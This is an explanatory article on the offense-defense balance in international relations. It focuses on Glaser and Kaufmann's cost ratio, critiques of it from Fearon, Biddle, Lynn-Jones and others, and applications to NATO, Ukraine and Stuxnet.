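# Measuring the Offense-Defense Balance: Glaser and Kaufmann's Cost Ratio and Its Limits

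## What the offense-defense balance is and why its measurement was disputed

In international relations, the offense-defense balance describes how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully, given the weapons, terrain and methods of warfare of the time. Scholars speak of offensive advantage, or offense dominance, when attacking becomes comparatively easy, and of defensive advantage when holding ground does. Since the late 1970s, many scholars have used the balance to explain why some periods saw arms races and frequent wars while others stayed fairly quiet. That explanation requires knowing which side the balance favored in a given period, and by the 1980s there was serious doubt that anyone could determine this.

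Offense-defense theory starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Within a country, people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. States have no police to call, and what they buy for protection usually threatens other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies, whether or not Britain intended to.

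### Jervis's two variables

Jervis argued that how severe this dilemma is depends largely on whether attack or defense is easier, and on whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

He wrote that the offense has the advantage when "it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. He then split this into two questions. Does a state have to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack? And with the forces both sides already have, is it better to strike first or to absorb an attack? Technology and geography largely determine the answers. Rivers, mountains and buffer zones slow an attacker and expose its troops, while a state whose weapons can easily be destroyed on the ground has an incentive to use them early.

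Telling the two kinds of forces apart is harder. Fortifications are clearly defensive because they can't be moved into a neighbor's territory. Russia's broad railway gauge was also defensive, since it complicated supply for any army crossing the border, including a Russian one. Heavy mobile artillery is at the other extreme because it is most useful to a state that has to break through enemy fortifications. Much equipment falls in between. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Jervis thought that no simple definition would sort every weapon, but that many could be classified by asking whether they were more useful in attack or in defense.

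Combining the two variables gave him four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | The most dangerous world: arms races are likely and crises turn into wars | The security dilemma operates, but mildly; this is closest to most periods of history |
| Observers can tell them apart | There may be no security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning of it | The safest world: states can defend themselves without alarming anyone |

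Jervis placed Europe before the First World War close to the most dangerous world, but wrote that it would have been in the safest one if its leaders had understood the weapons they owned. The classification of this heavily studied case therefore depends on whether the analyst goes by the weapons or by what people believed about them.

### What should happen when offense gains

The first prediction concerns arms races. Suppose that defense has the advantage and a state can offset each new dollar of its rival's forces with 50 cents of its own. The rival adds $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the rival responds with $25 million, and the buildup ends after about $200 million in total spending. If offsetting each dollar costs $1.50 instead, the same $100 million leads to a response of $150 million, then $225 million, with no natural stopping point. These figures are invented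 to illustrate Jervis's reasoning. The race also depends on whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If the state's first response consists of immovable forts, the rival faces no new threat that it must offset.

Preemption, an attack launched because the other side seems about to attack, follows from the value of moving first. Stephen Van Evera (1998) explained it with force ratios in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*. If a surprise strike turns a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage, it gains the attacker little when conquest requires three to one, but decides the war when conquest requires only 1.5 to one. Both governments know this before the crisis begins.

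James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed in 1995 why this can defeat even governments that would both prefer a deal. Let two states divide a territory worth 100, and let a war cost each of them 10. If whoever strikes first wins 55 percent of the time, then attacking is worth 55 minus 10, or 45, to either side. The two need at least 90 between them to stay at peace, and there is 100 to share. Now raise the first striker's odds to 65 percent. Attacking is worth 55 to each, they need 110 between them, and no division of the territory will hold. In Fearon's general form, with *p_f* for a state's chance of winning if it strikes first, *p_s* for its chance if it strikes second, and *c_A* and *c_B* for the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize, peace fails when

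*p_f* − *p_s* > *c_A* + *c_B*.

An even split would still leave both states better off than fighting, but neither can trust the other to keep to it.

Offensive advantage should also make war more likely in more direct ways. Conquest takes less effort and succeeds more often, which tempts greedy states. States with no wish to expand may decide that they cannot defend their present borders and need their neighbor's hills or raw materials to survive. And if leaders expect a war to be short and bring few losses, they have less reason to avoid it. Jervis found all of these effects in the crisis of 1914. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded governments that attackers win, and each army believed that moving first would disrupt the enemy's mobilization. The navies, by contrast, prepared to defend themselves, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in port.

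The theory has relied too heavily on the 1914 case, however. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) pointed out that this case was both the main source of the theory's hypotheses and the main test of them. Fearon also doubted that strong offense makes war more likely. Where offense is strong, he argued, wars end more often in total victory or defeat, so an attacker also risks losing everything and may prefer not to attack. He counted 0.14 wars a year between great powers from 1648 to 1789, an age of sieges and stalemates, compared with 0.04 a year from 1815 to 1913, when wars were shorter and battles more decisive.

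Van Evera replied that the argument was sound as deduction but that very few policymakers had ever argued that way. This is a fair point about motives, but it does not explain the count of wars. Later work has not confirmed the simple prediction. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005) ran statistical models of wars and militarized disputes across the international system, and their results cast doubt on the claim that shifts in the balance have an important effect on either. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, accept that strong offense makes war more likely but dispute that it always leaves states worse off. In their formal model, states do worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long.

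### Six definitions that can disagree

Every one of these tests needs a way to decide when offense was strong, and here the literature had no common practice. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann collected six definitions that earlier writers had used:

- how easily an attacker can take territory;
- how much the attacker must spend relative to the defender;
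- what conquest costs compared with what the territory is worth;
- how strong the incentive is to strike first;
- how much territory actually changes hands in wars;
- whether the weapons of the day have characteristics that suit attack or defense.

Jervis alone supplied material for several of them. His general statement concerns the ease of taking territory, his dollar-for-dollar question concerns relative spending, and his question about absorbing the blow concerns the incentive to strike first. An invented case shows that the six can give opposite answers, so they can't be treated as rough versions of the same idea.

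Suppose a country spends $10 billion on the forces guarding an oil province, and its neighbor would need $30 billion worth of forces to take it. Measured by relative spending, defense has a three-to-one advantage. But if the oil is worth $50 billion to the neighbor, conquest would bring a $20 billion profit, so offense has the advantage when cost is compared with value. If the oil runs out and the province is worth only $5 billion, defense has the advantage by this second measure too, although the forces and terrain are the same. If a surprise raid on the defender's airfields would cut the neighbor's cost from $30 billion to $20 billion, the neighbor has a good reason to strike first, even though it must still outspend the defender two to one.

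Measuring the balance by how much territory changes hands also confuses the ease of attack with power, meaning the attacker's resources relative to its opponent's. If conquering the province costs $30 billion, a neighbor that can afford only $20 billion and has no surprise raid available will leave it alone, and an analyst looking at the map will conclude that defense was strong. If the neighbor has $60 billion, it will take the whole province, and the same analyst will conclude that offense was strong, even though the cost of conquest hasn't changed. Unless a theory about the ease of attack separates the two, every victory of a large country over a small one will look like evidence of offensive advantage.

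Nuclear weapons are a real case in which two ways of measuring the balance give opposite results. No country can reliably protect its cities from them, so offense has a complete advantage if the measure is ease of destruction. But an attacker that faces retaliation cannot expect to conquer anything, so Jervis treated the result as equivalent to the primacy of defense. The absence of war between the major powers after 1945 supports offense-defense theory on Jervis's reading but counts heavily against it if offense has the advantage.

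The choice of definition also affected whether the nineteenth century supported the theory. Fearon judged it a time of stronger offense and fewer wars, which contradicts the theory. Van Evera had found that the record since 1815 supports it, using a broader definition that also includes alliances and diplomacy. He kept that definition in his 1998 article, a companion to Glaser and Kaufmann's. Fearon attributed the disagreement to the definition, writing that Van Evera's historical argument depended almost entirely on whether Britain and Bismarck were acting to restrain aggressors. Fearon thought that counting such diplomacy as part of the balance comes close to explaining peace by the fact that states were behaving peacefully.

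### Levy's verdict and the trouble with measuring

Jack Levy, a political scientist who compiled much of the data on great-power wars, had argued in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) that the concept was too vague to be useful in theory or in the study of history. His main reason was that writers switched between definitions without noticing, so a hypothesis that made sense under one definition became implausible, or true by definition, under another. For example, if "offense has the advantage" means that attackers tend to win territory, then the claim that attackers win more territory when offense has the advantage is true by definition. Levy did allow, in a passage that Fearon quotes, that someone using an outcome-based definition could still legitimately try to predict how often wars occur. He also stressed that governments base their decisions on what they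 believe about the balance, which may differ a good deal from the actual balance. He found that earlier writers often disagreed about how to classify past centuries of warfare.

A settled definition would have removed some of the dispute, but measurement would still have been difficult in practice. Jervis faced this difficulty when he tried to judge whether the conventional weapons of the 1970s favored offense or defense. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war suggested that missiles costing $20,000 could destroy tanks costing half a million dollars, which seemed to restore the advantage to defense. Closer study of the war undermined that conclusion, and Jervis offered no firm judgment. He knew the prices of individual weapons but had no way to work out from them the cost of stopping an army.

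Fearon thought it was close to impossible to judge from a period's technology whether it favored offense or defense. Inventions with opposing effects arrive together. Nineteenth-century armies gained both railways, which moved them faster, and breech-loading rifles, which made attacking more dangerous. The same invention may help one state's attack and another state's defense, so there may be no single figure for the balance worldwide. A weapon's effect also depends on how armies use it and what they combine it with. A German tank force broke through the Ardennes in 1940, but a properly concentrated French one would have been the best means of cutting it off.

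Fearon's alternative was to infer the balance from the wars themselves, treating long wars of attrition as a sign of strong defense and short, decisive ones as a sign of strong offense. This avoids sorting weapons into offensive and defensive, and it may be good enough for comparing centuries. Fearon conceded that it cannot track change from one decade to the next, because there are too few wars. It offers very little help to a government deciding what to buy next year. It can also mislead, since an invention that makes battles more decisive for both sides will shorten wars without favoring the attacker.

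The doubts have persisted. Bressler and colleagues still had to choose among several definitions before building their model, and Blagden (2021) opened *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* by asking whether a meaningful balance exists at all. Glaser and Kaufmann believed that it does and that a ratio of costs could express it. In their 1998 article, they sought to answer the criticisms that scholars had no agreed definition of the offense-defense balance and no way to measure it.

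## The case for measurement: Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio

Glaser and Kaufmann define the offense-defense balance in terms of relative spending. If a defender has spent X on its forces, and an attacker would have to spend Y on forces able to take the defender's territory, the balance is the cost ratio Y/X. Larger values favor defense. If a defender guards an oil province with $10 billion of forces and an attacker would need $30 billion of forces to take it, the balance is 3. If the attacker would need only $5 billion of forces, the balance is 1/2.

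The ratio deliberately leaves out how rich the two countries are. To judge an attacker's prospects, an analyst has to bring power back in:

prospects = (attacker's resources ÷ defender's resources) ÷ (Y/X)

Suppose the attacker can spend twice as much as the defender. If the balance is 3, dividing 2 by 3 gives 2/3, so the attacker can afford only two-thirds of the forces it needs. If the balance is 1.5, the same calculation gives 4/3, so the attacker can afford a third more than it needs. The lower balance makes conquest possible even though neither country's wealth has changed. An attacker with five times the defender's resources would win in both cases.

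### Six specifications

Calculating Y, the investment an attacker needs to take territory, requires knowing what the attacker wants, how well both sides fight and which costs count. Glaser and Kaufmann settled these matters with six specifications.

The ratio has to include losses from fighting as well as the price of the forces. If two attackers each need a $30 billion army, but one expects to lose 5,000 soldiers and the other 500,000, conquest is easier for the first.

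The cost ratio also depends on the attacker's territorial goal. Seizing a strip along the border may take a small part of the forces needed to occupy the whole country, so the ratio between the same two armies can be low for the strip and high for the country. An article in Military Strategy Magazine criticized a Cold War assessment of NATO by the political scientist John Mearsheimer on these grounds. Mearsheimer had assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only if it was sure of winning without a long war of attrition, and had not anticipated opportunistic grabs of territory that NATO was poorly prepared to repel.

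The relevant outcome is that of the whole war, because an attacker can win its first battles with few losses and still run out of troops before it reaches its goal. Critics such as Keir Lieber, whose argument Blagden summarizes, object that governments are unlikely to attack if they expect their first operation to fail, so the theory also has to work for single operations.

The optimality assumption is that attacker and defender both choose the best forces and strategy available to them. Without it, every blunder would look like a change in the balance. The political scientist Barry Posen wrote in 2025 that the defense of France in 1940 was brittle in the center, where the Germans came through the Ardennes. Under the assumption, the balance in 1940 depends on what Germany would have needed against a well-placed defense, so the speed of its actual victory is poor evidence of the balance. Critics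 have attacked the assumption because it keeps military skill, meaning how well a state chooses strategy and uses its forces, out of the ratio.

Glaser and Kaufmann also measured the balance between two particular states, not for the world. The German army that overran France could not cross the English Channel, so the technology of 1940 did not produce a single balance. Fearon's worry that there may be no worldwide figure therefore does not rule out the ratio, but it does limit what anyone can say about whole historical periods. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, advised scholars to stop looking for "the" balance, since different kinds may exist for the world, a region and a pair of states.

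### The compound balance

A pair of states has two ratios, called directional balances, because A may find it easy to attack B while B finds it hard to attack A. Glaser and Kaufmann multiplied the two to get a compound balance, which shows whether attacking or defending is the cheaper way to gain security.

In one of Glaser and Kaufmann's examples, the directional balances are 1/2 and 6, and the compound balance is 3. In another, both are 3, and the compound balance is 9. The table applies these ratios to an opponent with $12 billion of forces that it can use for either attack or defense. The dollar figures are invented.

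| | Cost of defending against the opponent | Cost of conquering the opponent | Conquering ÷ defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (balances of 1/2 and 6) | $2 billion | $6 billion | 3 |
| State B (balances of 1/2 and 6) | $24 billion | $72 billion | 3 |
| Either state (balances of 3 and 3) | $4 billion | $36 billion | 9 |

Suppose states A and B each have $12 billion in forces. A can conquer B with half of what B has, or $6 billion. B would need six times A's forces to conquer A, so A can hold B off with a sixth of what B has, or $2 billion. B needs $24 billion to be safe from A and $72 billion to conquer it. B is worse off than A, but attacking costs three times as much as defending for both states.

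The ratio of the cost of conquest to the cost of defense is always the same for both states. Let *r*<sub>A</sub> be the balance when A attacks, *r*<sub>B</sub> the balance when B attacks, and *F* the cost of the opponent's forces. Conquest costs A *r*<sub>A</sub>*F* and defense costs it *F*/*r*<sub>B</sub>, so the ratio for A is *r*<sub>A</sub>*r*<sub>B</sub>. The same steps give the same product for B. If the product is below 1, attacking is the cheaper way for both states to become secure, which is the situation offense-defense theorists fear most.

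Even with a compound balance of 3, A can conquer B if B can't outspend it two to one. The compound balance is useful for understanding the incentives of two states that both want security, but forecasting whether A could take B's territory requires knowing the directional balance and the two countries' resources.

### Five factors that change the price of conquest

Some theorists think that only technology should count. According to Blagden, they argue that geography differs from case to case and that a theory with many causes can explain any outcome after the fact. Glaser and Kaufmann included five factors because each changes the attacker's costs.

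The usual rule is that mobility helps the attacker and firepower helps the defender. A mobile attacker can mass its troops at one point before the defender reacts, while firepower does most damage to troops who leave cover to advance. Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), tested such claims against railroads, the artillery and small-arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons, and disputed that some innovations favor offense and others defense. Defenders also need mobility, to reinforce a threatened point and to counterattack, and attackers need firepower to break through. This is a strong objection to classifying weapons as offensive or defensive, but a weaker objection to the cost ratio, because an analyst can recalculate the ratio with both sides having the new weapon. If both armies acquire tanks and the attacker now needs to spend twice as much as the defender to conquer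 it, rather than three times as much, tanks have helped offense between those two states.

**Geography.** Rivers and mountains slow an attacker and force it onto predictable routes. Forests and cities give defenders cover. Distance lengthens the attacker's supply lines while the defender falls back toward its own depots. These effects are often one-sided. A mountain range just inside A's border protects A's cities but not the plain on B's side, and a country whose capital is 50 kilometers from the frontier has less room to retreat than a neighbor whose capital is 800 kilometers away. This asymmetry is the main reason a pair's two directional balances can be as far apart as 1/2 and 6. Technology can also change the value of terrain. Blagden suggests that Vietnam's jungles might have hindered American forces less if thermal-imaging cameras had been common.

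Large armies on both sides tend to favor defense, because the defender can cover its whole front. On a 500-kilometer border, each of 5 divisions has to hold 100 kilometers, while each of 25 has to hold only 20. The balance between two countries can therefore change even if their relative power does not. Suppose that a defender with $10 billion of forces has a balance of 3, so an attacker needs $30 billion of forces to conquer it. If doubling the defender's forces raises the balance to 4, the attacker needs $80 billion. The second $10 billion of defense therefore costs the attacker another $50 billion. Jervis asks how much it takes to offset the rival's next dollar, which here is $5, while the ratio for the whole force is 4.

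**Nationalism** raises Y because soldiers usually fight harder for their own country than for someone else's territory, and because a hostile population forces the attacker to leave troops behind as an occupation force.

If an attacker can use captured factories, fuel or food before the war ends, it needs fewer of its own resources to make further gains. An attacker that needs $30 billion of forces but can expect to seize $6 billion worth of resources along the way has to provide only $24 billion itself. If the defender destroys everything as it retreats, the attacker has to provide the full $30 billion.

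Glaser and Kaufmann leave out alliances, which Van Evera includes. An ally mostly adds to one side's resources. If a partner doubles the forces in the oil province to $20 billion and the price of conquest rises to $60 billion, the attacker faces a harder task but the balance is still 3. Whether other states join a coalition may also depend on how easy they think conquest is, so including alliances would mix up a cause with one of its effects.

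Glaser and Kaufmann also treated first-move advantages separately. The surprise raid in the oil province example lowers the balance from 3 to 2, and the incentive to strike first comes from that difference. Defense has the advantage at both values, so a single ratio can't show how much a government would gain by moving early.

### From a simulated war to a ratio

Military analysts already had a method, net assessment, that could estimate the cost of the attacking force needed. They use it to judge whether one side's forces could carry out a given mission against the other side's. To find the offense-defense balance, an analyst keeps the defender's forces fixed and enlarges the attacker's step by step until the attack succeeds. The balance is the cost of the smallest attacking force that succeeds divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

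Glaser and Kaufmann took their example from the Cold War. In *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, Posen (1984) had found that a Warsaw Pact offensive against NATO in Central Europe would fail with a 1.2 to 1 advantage in forces. The balance, expressed as a ratio of forces, must therefore have been above 1.2. To find out how far above, an analyst would have to repeat the assessment at 1.5 to 1, 2 to 1 and so on until the Pact broke through.

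Counting the forces is a large part of the work. Frances Lussier's Congressional Budget Office study, *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (1988), used the US Army's scores for weapons. The Army rated each weapon against a standard model of its type, so that an M60A1 tank counted as 1 and the newer M1A1 as 1.34, and then weighted each type by its importance in combat. Each division's total could then be expressed as a fraction of an American armored division's. On this scale, the Warsaw Pact's 121 divisions counted as 75 and NATO's 72 as 49, which reduced the Pact's advantage from 1.7:1 to about 1.5:1.

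Assumptions about mobilization made a larger difference. If NATO responded at once, France fought, and Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed out, the Pact's advantage never exceeded 1.3 to 1. If NATO responded a week later, France stayed out and the least prepared Soviet divisions were ready within 25 days, the Pact's advantage two days after it mobilized was above 3.7 to 1. Most experts put the highest theater-wide ratio NATO could withstand between 1.2 and 2.0. Lussier's middle case was 1.5 to 1.7 for most of the period, within that range. She warned that such ratios could not predict the winner. The scores also omitted training, morale, leadership, support equipment and aircraft. Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, gave NATO credit for its larger effort in command and logistics and found the two sides' ground forces roughly equal.

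Turning a force ratio into a cost ratio requires pricing each side's forces. Suppose an attacker needs 60 divisions to defeat 40, a force ratio of 1.5. If each of its divisions costs $2 billion and each of the defender's costs $3 billion, both sides pay $120 billion and the cost ratio is 1. Lussier's estimates show how much these prices can matter. Barriers along the border between the two Germanies would have cost at most $5 billion and might have reduced the Warsaw Pact's force ratio by 20 percent ten days after it mobilized, while an additional American division would have cost $41 billion through 2008 and reduced the ratio by 2 percent at the 60-day point. To make up for a 20 percent reduction, the Pact would have needed 25 percent more forces. The effect of the barriers on the cost ratio depends on what those extra forces would have cost, but Lussier priced only NATO's options.

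### Is war too uncertain to measure?

Mearsheimer and the strategist Colin Gray objected that war is too uncertain for this kind of prediction. If analysts can't tell in advance which side would win, they can't find the point at which the attacker starts winning.

Glaser and Kaufmann replied that a rough estimate is often enough. If an analyst estimates the balance at 6 and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true value lies between 3 and 12, so defense has the advantage anywhere in that range. The reply works less well when the estimate is close to 1. With the same margin of error, an estimate of 1.2 means the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.4, so either offense or defense could have the advantage.

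To conquer a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, an attacker would need forces able to destroy or intercept nearly all of the defender's warheads. Those forces cost far more than additional warheads, so no plausible error in estimating the cost ratio would change which side has the advantage. The ratio thus supports Jervis's reading of the nuclear case.

Analysts often need to know only whether the balance has shifted, and in which direction. An analyst who always overestimates the cost ratio by half will measure a fall from 3 to 2 as a fall from 4.5 to 3, but will still be right that the ratio fell by a third. Lussier made a similar argument for her force ratios, expecting small errors in the two sides' scores to cancel out. Comparing estimates over time in this way works only if the error stays the same, which is least likely when a new technology changes how armies fight.

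The First World War seems to be a serious problem for this position because governments are thought to have misjudged the balance disastrously. Glaser and Kaufmann answered that leaders in 1914 already had the evidence to recognize their errors but failed to use it. They relied on Van Evera (1984), who described Europeans as increasingly confident in the attack while repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railroads were giving defenders a large and growing advantage.

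Lieber, in *The New History of World War I* (2007), disputes that German leaders made the error. He argues that newly available evidence strongly suggests they expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway to dominate Europe. If he is right, 1914 is a much weaker example of false beliefs about the offense causing a war, but a better example of measurement, because German leaders judged the coming war roughly correctly.

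Glaser and Kaufmann left it to further research to show whether net assessment is reliable in general. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine provided some discouraging evidence. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), found that leading experts had grossly overestimated Russia's military and expected a quick and decisive war. The historian Hew Strachan gave some of the reasons in a foreword, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2024). Analysts had compared Russia's 900,000 active troops with Ukraine's 209,000, an advantage of more than four to one. But in late December 2021 the Financial Times put the force on the border at 175,000, which was smaller than Ukraine's active military. Strachan also thought forecasters gave too little weight to Ukrainians' defending their homeland, and he called the common rule that an attacker needs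 three-to-one superiority "profoundly misleading."

Better use of Glaser and Kaufmann's categories would have corrected some of this. Nationalism is one of their five factors, and their procedure estimates the required advantage for each pair of states instead of assuming that it is always three to one. *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024), a reply to Cohen and O'Brien, took a position closer to Gray's, arguing that wars are inherently hard to predict. The record is more mixed. Michael Kofman, in *The Russia-Ukraine War: Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics*, writes that after the first month the fighting began to follow the historical pattern of large conventional wars, with long periods of attrition and attempts to break through prepared defenses. The opening phase had departed from expectations in Russia's force employment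 (how it used its troops and weapons) and in Ukraine's defense, and a count of troops and tanks could not have shown either in advance.

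## The case against: skill cannot be held constant

Glaser and Kaufmann would treat Russia's blunders of early 2022 as poor military skill and keep them out of the offense-defense balance. To do that, an analyst has to know how a competent Russian army would have fought, but the best strategy may not be clear until a war has shown what worked. In *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998), an exchange of letters, Stacie Goddard, then at Columbia University, and Bernard Finel of Georgetown University objected that the cost ratio conflates the balance with power and skill.

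### Two battles on the same ground

Two offensives on the Somme, in northern France, illustrate the problem. The British attacked there on July 1, 1916, after a week of shelling, and had gained about seven miles by November. On March 21, 1918, the Germans attacked over the same ground with similar weapons, shelled the British for about five hours and broke through. Within two weeks they had advanced about 40 miles. The biggest change was in method. German gunners tried to stun the defenders instead of flattening their trenches, and small groups of infantry bypassed strongpoints, leaving them for later troops to clear. An analyst who used British methods of 1916 to estimate the cost of a breakthrough in 1918 would have greatly overestimated it.

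Glaser and Kaufmann assess the balance by wars rather than individual battles, which weakens the example. The German offensive of 1918 failed to separate the British army from the French, and Germany signed an armistice that November. The cost of defeating the Allies may therefore have been as high in 1918 as in 1916. But Germany's defeat doesn't prove this. American troops were arriving and Germany was running short of men, so its enemies' greater resources could have defeated it even if the cost of attacking had fallen.

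The defenders were learning too. On July 15, 1918, a French army east of Reims left only a few men in its front line, kept its main force farther back and stopped a German attack of much the same kind. This suggests the March breakthrough happened because one side was ahead of the other, which Glaser and Kaufmann would call a difference in skill.

The best "available" strategy can mean two things. If it means the best methods that armies knew in 1916, then the balance shifted when the Germans learned better ones, and the cost ratio partly measures skill. If it means whatever would have worked with the weapons of 1916, whether or not anyone had thought of it, then the balance may have stayed the same, but nobody in 1916 could have calculated it. A historian can use the second meaning, but a government deciding what to buy has to use the first.

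Lynn-Jones cites Glaser and Kaufmann's reply to the letters for the view that offense-defense theory is structural, meaning that it explains what states do by the external constraints they face. How well an army fights is a fact about that army, so a structural theory leaves it out. This is a good reason to leave skill out of the ratio, but it doesn't help an analyst find the best strategy before the war.

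Goddard and Finel also pointed out interaction effects, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose tanks lower the cost ratio between two skilled armies from 3 to 2. Between two unskilled armies, the tanks get lost or outrun their fuel, and the ratio stays at 3. The effect of tanks on the balance therefore depends on the level of skill assumed. Glaser and Kaufmann assume the highest level, which gives a single answer but may describe very few real armies.

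### Biddle's rival theory

Stephen Biddle argued in *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001) that force employment, or how skillfully armies use their forces, matters more than technology or the size of the armies in deciding whether attacks succeed. Since the late nineteenth century, firepower has been so lethal that attackers have to do several difficult things at once: mass at one point, keep their troops hidden and spread out, fire heavily enough to stop the defenders from shooting back, and push through any gap before it closes. The attack is more likely to succeed if the defender has put its troops in too shallow a belt or kept no mobile reserve.

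Biddle tested his theory on the German offensive of March 1918, a useful case because the rival explanations predict different results. The weapons were the same as during the long stalemate, so a theory based on technology would predict that the attack would stall. The Germans had adopted the new methods and the British had crowded too many troops near the front, so Biddle's theory would predict a breakthrough, and the Germans did break through.

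He also studied the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army with very few losses, and traced the result to a large gap in skill combined with new technology. Simulations of one tank battle supported this explanation, since American losses rose sharply if analysts either corrected the Iraqis' mistakes or took away the Americans' most advanced equipment. Goddard and Finel were worried about this kind of interaction between skill and technology.

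These results are strong evidence against forecasting battles from weapons and troop numbers. They are weaker evidence against a ratio that assumes equal skill, because in both cases one side fought much better than the other. To refute the ratio, Biddle would need pairs of equally skilled armies whose chances of attacking successfully stayed the same whatever their weapons and terrain. His theory even helps Glaser and Kaufmann a little, because it describes what skilled attackers and defenders do.

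It does show how little the balance may tell a forecaster. Lynn-Jones suggested that skill could count as part of a state's power. The calculation of an attacker's prospects then becomes

prospects = (resource advantage × skill advantage) ÷ (Y/X)

If the balance is 3, an attacker with 1.2 times the defender's resources and equal skill can afford only 0.4 of what it needs. If the attacker gets three times as much out of each dollar as the defender does, it has 1.2 times what it needs and should win, even though the cost ratio is still 3. If gaps in skill are often this large, an analyst could measure the balance correctly and still be wrong about who wins most wars.

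Biddle's variable, force employment, is no easier to measure in advance. Lynn-Jones noted that it's unclear how to assess it before a state has fought at least one war. He also pointed out that Biddle was explaining battles and offered no hypotheses about arms races or the frequency of wars.

### A war game with a price list

An experiment could keep skill constant without requiring anyone to know the best strategy. Lynn-Jones imagined an annual series of mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander has to hold a position and gets a fixed budget to spend on troops and any conventional weapons at current prices. Nuclear weapons are excluded because they might make the defender unbeatable. The attacking commander's budget rises from one battle to the next until the attacker wins at a set rate, such as 70 or 90 percent of the time.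 The balance is the attacker's budget divided by the defender's.

Suppose the defender has $100 million, and the attacker wins 70 percent of the time with $240 million and 90 percent of the time with $320 million. The balance is 2.4 at the first threshold and 3.2 at the second. Lynn-Jones accepted that the choice of threshold is arbitrary and compared his measure to the consumer price index, which tracks a basket of goods that hardly anyone buys but still shows whether prices are rising. If attackers with new drones win 70 percent of the time with $200 million the following year, the balance has fallen from 2.4 to 2. The terrain, the rules and the army are the same, so the drones are the obvious explanation.

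Commanders who fight the same battle every year will learn from it, and if attackers learn faster than defenders, the cost ratio will fall without any new weapon. The ratio would have made the change between the two Somme offensives look like a change in technology.

The experiment also leaves out much of what Glaser and Kaufmann wanted to count. It covers a battle for one position rather than a whole war. Nobody at Fort Irwin is defending a homeland, and no attacker has to occupy a hostile city. Because American troops fight on both sides, the result is weak evidence about Russia and Ukraine. Lynn-Jones designed the experiment to measure a worldwide balance of technology, not a ratio between two named states. He conceded that the balance would be difficult to calculate for past eras and that the experiment could not reveal what past leaders had believed.

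Cyber operations look like a better subject for such experiments, since the players can use real tools. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), Valeriano suggested using war games to study an operation's chances of success. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, had already tried to get the data. In 2015 she asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took. The exercise existed to teach, as Slayton explained in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), and the organizer replied that they didn't count attempts because recording each one would distract the intruders. The organizer also said the exercise was too artificial to be a good source of data.

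### Putting skill and value into the balance

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, stopped trying to remove skill. She defined the balance for one operation between particular adversaries, with whatever abilities they have, and compared two quantities:

- the value of the attack to the attacker, minus its cost;
- the value of the defense to the defender, minus its cost.

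Skill affects the cost of both attack and defense. Large computer systems contain many flaws, and a defender is unlikely to find every one before an attacker finds one it can use. But Slayton wrote in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that a well-run organization can check its software for common errors, scan continually for flaws and install updates, and that it has full access to its own systems. She attributed much of the apparent advantage of offense to bad management by defenders and to the simpler goals of attackers. Stealing data is often cheap, but damaging machinery also requires knowing how it works, which engineers may never have written down.

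Her main case was Stuxnet, a worm built by the United States and Israel that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and came to light in 2010. She estimated that the attack cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the defense tens of millions, while both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year.

With $300 million for the attack and $30 million for the defense, the cost ratio is 10, a large defensive advantage. Subtracting each cost from $10 billion leaves $9.7 billion for the attacker and $9.97 billion for the defender, which are nearly equal. Slayton concluded that leaders were unlikely to have focused on costs. The $9.7 billion figure probably overstates the attacker's benefit, because she judged that Stuxnet delayed the program by less than three months. At $10 billion a year, three months are worth $2.5 billion, still several times the cost of the attack.

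Her measure is better than the cost ratio for explaining why a government would pay for such an operation, but worse for finding out whether attacking has become easier. If the program had been worth only $100 million a year, the same attack would have wasted money, even though breaking into Natanz would have been just as hard.

### One cyberattack, two prices

Five years earlier, Malone, a US Army major, had priced Stuxnet in his master's thesis, *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (2012), and reached the opposite answer. He estimated that each dollar spent on attack matched about seven dollars spent on defense, a cost ratio of 0.14.

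| | Malone | Slayton |
|---|---|---|
| Labor for the attack | $3.5 million: ten people for four years at US government salaries | Hackers and nuclear engineers; skilled labor dominates the cost |
| Intelligence about the plant | No separate line | The great expense of the operation |
| Total cost of the attack | $4.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Total cost of the defense | $34.3 million | Tens of millions |
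| Cost ratio (Y/X) | 0.14 | Roughly 10 |

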